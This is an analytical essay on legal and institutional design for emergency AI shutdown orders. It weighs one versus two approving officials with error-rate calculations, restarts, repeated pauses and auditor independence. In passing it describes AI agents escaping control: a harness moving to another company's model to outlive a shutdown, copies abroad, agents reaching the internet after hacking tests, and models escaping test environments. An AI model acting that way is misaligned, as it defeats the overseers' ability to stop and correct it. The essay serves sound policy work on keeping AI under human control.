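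Courts also have time to review an order to shut down an AI system, whereas no court could review a nuclear launch in time to matter. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did so on June 2, eight weeks after the seizure. Eight weeks would still be a long time for an AI company to have its main product switched off.

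Private companies control the means of shutting down their AI systems, so an official who wants to shut one down has to rely on them. Vermeer says that cutting off a system in one building may only require someone to "unplug a cable", while cutting one off worldwide would be almost impossible. In September the Senate blocked a bill that would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems.

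Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests a design that would give the government much more control. Each data-center chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This would bring the always/never dilemma to AI, because a broken transmitter could stop every AI system that hospitals and utilities rely on, and anyone who stole the signal could keep a dangerous system running.

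Even a company that obeys a shutdown order may not be able to stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", a small program that gives the model its instructions and memory. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can connect to another company's. Nguyen thinks the only guaranteed way to stop the agent is to shut down the internet. That may be too pessimistic, since investigators could find and delete the harness. Still, an order against one developer might only interrupt the agent.

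### Can a shutdown be undone?

Restarting a model doesn't undo the harm done while it was off. The June order came with no warning or transition period and hurt the people who defend computer networks, according to CEPA, a think tank. The government took several weeks to lift it, and Chinese competitors gained ground.

The effects of an order cutting off an AI model can be harder to reverse in hospitals. Losing a model that checks scans mainly slows the work if doctors also read them. But if the hospital has cut staff because the model does the first reading, some patients will wait longer for treatment, and a few could die, even if a court overturns the order two weeks later.

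In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in less than an hour and a half, but hospitals canceled operations that day and some organizations needed days to recover. A cloud model should be easier to restore, because nobody has to repair the customers' machines, but it could still take much longer to recover than an emergency order takes to cancel.

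Infrastructure adds the risk that one failure will cause others. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) raises this concern about highly interconnected power grids and financial systems. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models, so one order could disrupt many of them overnight. An opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that a kill switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. That is a fair warning about shutting down every model or the internet, but it is not a good reason to oppose suspending one account or stopping a test.

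Switching to another company's model would reduce the damage from a shutdown, but it could also help a rogue agent survive. The agent can switch at once, while a hospital has to test a new model before trusting it with patients. A shutdown could therefore seriously harm careful users and barely slow the system it was meant to stop, unless hospitals had already tested a replacement.

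## Should an AI emergency order need one official or two?

One official should be enough to order a short pause of one AI system, but two should have to agree to extend the pause or apply it to many systems. A simple calculation supports this, because a mistaken short pause does little harm compared with a missed emergency, while a mistaken national shutdown could do as much harm as it was meant to prevent. But the calculation also shows that if the officials know no more when the pause runs out than when it began, requiring both of them to extend it will let too many dangerous systems restart.

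### Two kinds of mistake

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of choosing projects when everyone involved sometimes misjudges them. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two offices approve it in turn, while in a polyarchy either of two firms can approve it alone. If the people are equally good judges in both, the hierarchy rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

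If we replace the project with an emergency order, accepting a bad project becomes a false alarm and rejecting a good one becomes a miss. Let a be the chance that an official orders a halt when there is no emergency, and b the chance that the official fails to order one when there is. Suppose the officials' errors are independent, so one official's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

If two officials must agree to issue an emergency order, a false alarm happens only when both are wrong, but a real emergency is missed when either is wrong. If either official can issue the order alone, the reverse is true.

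| Rule | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | If a is 5% and b is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | a | b | 5% and 10% |
| Both must agree | a² | 2b − b² | 0.25% and 19% |
| Either may act | 2a − a² | b² | 9.75% and 1% |

These percentages and the other inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often officials misjudge AI emergencies. With these inputs, requiring a second signature prevents 95 percent of false alarms and nearly doubles the number of missed emergencies.

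### What the mistakes cost

Choosing between the rules requires four more quantities. Let p be the chance that an emergency brought to the officials is real, before they judge the evidence. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a miss, and L the extra harm a real emergency does while the second official decides. One official's mistakes then do an average harm of (1 − p)aF + pbM.

A required second signature lowers the false-alarm rate by a(1 − a) and raises the miss rate by b(1 − b). It also causes the loss L in every real emergency that both officials recognize, which is a share (1 − b)² of them. Requiring both is therefore better than relying on one when

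(1 − p)a(1 − a)F > p[b(1 − b)M + (1 − b)²L]

If p is 0.1 and the delay does no harm, the second signature is worth having when a false alarm does more than about a fifth as much harm as a miss (F above about 0.21M).

Below that ratio, it is best to let either official act alone. Compared with having only one official, this adds exactly as many false alarms as requiring both signatures would remove, and prevents as many misses as requiring both would add. Sah and Stiglitz found the same threshold for approving projects. So if waiting does no harm, at least one of the two-official rules is always as good as a lone official or better.

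One official is best here only if waiting for a second does harm, and then only within a certain range. If the wait does a tenth as much harm as a miss, that range runs from 0.21M to 0.40M. If it does half as much, the range extends to about 1.16M.

The threshold also depends heavily on p, the share of cases reaching the officials that are real. If p is 1 in 100 and delay is harmless, requiring both signatures is better once F exceeds about 0.02M. If p is one half, F has to exceed 1.9M. A second signature is therefore more useful when officials see many weak warnings than when they see only cases that other people have already checked.

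An emergency order could also require approval from any two of three officials. The illustrative false-alarm rate would then be 0.7 percent and the miss rate 2.8 percent, both lower than for one official. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many approvals a committee of any size should require.

A proposed California ballot measure would create an AI safety commission with seven appointed members, according to its official summary, the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). If four votes were enough to issue an order, and the members judged independently, false alarms would fall to about 0.02 percent and misses to 0.3 percent. But committees take time to agree, as Sah and Stiglitz note at the start of their paper, and seven people who have read the same briefing won't judge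 independently.

### Shared evidence and shared loyalty

Two officials would often make the same mistake. Correlation measures how closely their errors are linked, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if the officials always err together, in which case two are no better than one. At a correlation of 0.5, requiring both to approve an order produces false alarms in 2.6 percent of harmless cases, compared with 0.25 percent if their errors were independent. Letting either act alone misses 5.5 percent of real emergencies, compared with 1 percent.

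When the two officials' errors are correlated, requiring a second signature helps less but adds the same delay. If p is 0.1 and waiting does a tenth as much harm as a miss, requiring both officials is better than requiring one when F exceeds 0.40M, provided their errors are independent. The threshold rises to 0.61M at a correlation of 0.5 and to 2.3M at 0.9.

A second official adds little protection against errors that both are likely to make. If a developer's records don't show what an agent did, everyone who relies on them is likely to miss the emergency, so letting a second official act alone helps little. Requiring a second signature also helps little if both officials believe the same faulty alert. Officers caught the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 because satellite and radar data contradicted their screens, and having more people look at the same screens would have helped much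 less.

Outside auditors could provide separate evidence, but they have ties to the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI labs, according to CalMatters. If both officials rely on one auditor, that pressure could lead them to miss the same danger. Newsom's experts want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, and UA.News reports that auditors would have to give regulators unredacted findings. It would be better still if each official heard from a different auditor.

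Even when the evidence is good, two secretaries loyal to the same president may make the same error, both finding the emergency he wants or both finding none. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized. It studied economic systems rather than cabinets, but the same thing could easily happen here, because how well the president picks people would determine whether both officials are good or both are poor.

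The calculation also assumes that the officials want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. They might also disagree about what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, points out that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" are "standards of judgment, not measurements". If a second official refuses to sign because he reads the phrase more narrowly, he isn't correcting a mistake.

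### Nuclear first use

For nuclear first use, a "real emergency" is a case where striking first would be better than waiting. Such cases must be very rare, and a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war. Suppose 1 in 100 of the first strikes a president seriously considers would be justified, and a mistaken strike would be only as bad as wrongly holding back. Requiring two people is then better even if the delay ruins every justified strike. This supports the plans to require concurrence, provided the president can't replace the second person at will.

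For launch under attack, if p is 0.1 and a delay is as bad as a miss, requiring both officials is still better when a mistaken launch is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a missed one. Many people would put the ratio higher than that, because submarines could still answer a real attack. But both officials would hear the same hurried briefing, so their judgments would be correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, a mistaken launch would have to be about 21 times as bad as a missed one to justify requiring both. The usual exemption for an attack under way therefore depends on the lack of independent evidence as well as the lack of time.

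### A 72-hour pause of one system

A three-day pause of a single AI system is a minor disruption by comparison. In a post that Common Dreams quotes, Amodei says Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, or at least fourteen times as long.

Suppose a mistaken pause does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100. If p is 0.1 and delay does no harm, the average harm is about 1.05 units with one official, 1.90 if two officials must agree, and 0.19 if either of the two may act. Letting either act remains the best of the three as long as at least 1 in about 190 warnings is real.

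Pausing a system that hospitals use every day would do more harm than delaying one in training. But an order can require less than a full pause. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the homeland security secretary to consider milder measures when writing the shutdown rules. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Any of these would make a false alarm less harmful, which strengthens the case for letting one person act quickly.

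### A long national shutdown

Shutting down every advanced system in the country for months would be a very expensive mistake if the danger were imaginary. Suppose that mistake would cause a loss of 100 units, and that failing to order a needed shutdown would cause the same loss. With p still at 0.1, the average loss is about 5.5 units if one official decides, 2.1 if two must agree, and 8.9 if either of the two may act alone. Delay adds little to the loss if a short pause has already stopped the suspect system.

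Someone who thinks that loss of control could kill everyone will put M far above F, which implies that either official alone should be able to order even a national shutdown. A critic could reply that M should include only the harm a shutdown would prevent beyond what the short pause already prevents, and that a shutdown can't reach copies running abroad. Both points lower M, but perhaps not by enough to justify requiring both officials. People who disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be will also disagree about how many signatures to require.

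### Restarting a halted system

If both officials must approve a restart, either can keep the system off, and if both must renew a halt, either can end it by refusing. A law therefore has to specify what happens when they disagree. Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no end date, so the system would stay off. If the orders expired, the system could be turned back on unless both officials agreed to renew them.

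The best default depends on what investigators have found. If they find nothing in three days of checking, the probability p that the system is dangerous is low, and the system should restart unless both officials want it kept off. If the checks leave a 50% chance that the system is dangerous, either official should be able to block the restart, unless keeping a safe system off would do more than about 1.9 times as much harm as restarting a dangerous one.

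A restart can also go wrong quickly, as it did in July, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet a day after hacking tests resumed. It would be safer to bring a system back in stages, with few users and limited tools at first.

### One official to pause, two to extend

These results suggest a sequence. Either of two officials could pause one system for up to 72 hours. The system would then restart unless a second official agreed to extend the pause, and any order covering more systems would need the same agreement. The extension would have an end date, and restarting the system before then would also take two officials. Because the second official would deliberate while the system was already off, waiting would do little harm, which almost eliminates the range of cases in which a lone official is best.

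The arrangement is weakest when the pause expires at the end of the third day. In a real emergency, at least one of the two officials would order the pause 99 percent of the time. But if an extension requires both, and they judge no better than they did on the first day, they would extend it only 81 percent of the time. About one dangerous system in five would then be running again after three days.

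The officials therefore need to get better evidence during the pause. If each official's miss rate fell from 10 percent to 2 percent by the time of the extension, only about 1 dangerous system in 20 would be running. Three days may be too short to gather that evidence, since the METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI and still couldn't explain everything they saw.

A third official would help even if nobody learned anything new. If any two of the three could extend the pause, about 96 percent of the dangerous systems would stay off, and fewer than 1 percent of the harmless ones would face an extension. A law should therefore probably name two people, rather than one, who can give the second signature.

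To work this way, the Kill Switch Act would need an end date, a second signature, and someone else who could order the first pause. A state official could fill that last role, and would be much less likely than a second cabinet secretary to share the president's blind spots.

That would work only if Congress left the states room to act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. It also reports that Lieu would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. Jacobs likewise describes her SAFE AI Act as a floor, according to Bureau of AI.

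### Repeated pauses

An official could avoid the second signature by ordering one pause after another. Ten in a row would keep a system off for a month. A law could forbid a second pause of the same system within 30 days, unless another official agreed or new evidence had appeared. It would have to treat a renamed or slightly altered version as the same system. Someone other than the official would also have to decide whether the evidence was new, because an official who wants another pause will usually find something to present as new evidence.

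Pauses ordered in good faith could also add up. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, and false alarms are presumably more common. If the officials reviewed 20 false alarms a year, one official would order about one unnecessary pause, and two officials who could each act alone would order about two. The country could tolerate two such pauses a year, but a company that had to stop its main product both times might not survive, so the law should perhaps compensate companies for pauses that prove unnecessary.

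### Blurred responsibility

Two officials may each be less careful than one. A person who knows that a colleague must also sign may skim the evidence and trust the colleague to catch any mistake. If this raised each official's false-alarm rate from 5 percent to more than about 22 percent, requiring two signatures would produce more false alarms than relying on one careful official. If either official can act alone, each may wait for the other to act. If waiting raised each official's miss rate above about 32 percent, the pair would miss more emergencies than one careful official would.

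But an official can sensibly accept somewhat weaker evidence when someone else also has to agree. Sah and Stiglitz note that an organization's structure will generally affect when its members say yes. If each official uses a slightly looser standard, so that false alarms rise from 5 to 10 percent and misses fall from 10 to 5 percent, requiring both to agree gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 9.75 percent. Both rates are lower than those of one official using the stricter standard.

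Requiring two officials works only if both still study the evidence for themselves. A law could require each to write down a decision and its reasons before seeing the other's, at least when extending an order, since there is time. It could also give one of them the main duty to respond to a warning within a fixed number of hours, so that neither could claim to have been waiting for the other.

### A second official the president can replace

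If the president can replace a second official who refuses, the replacement may be someone who always signs. The second signature would then only delay the order, leaving the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

A federal judge would be a better choice to rule on extensions, and three days is enough time for a short hearing. But a judge has to wait for a request, so the power to order the first pause should stay with officials who can act without being asked, including at least one whom the president can't remove.
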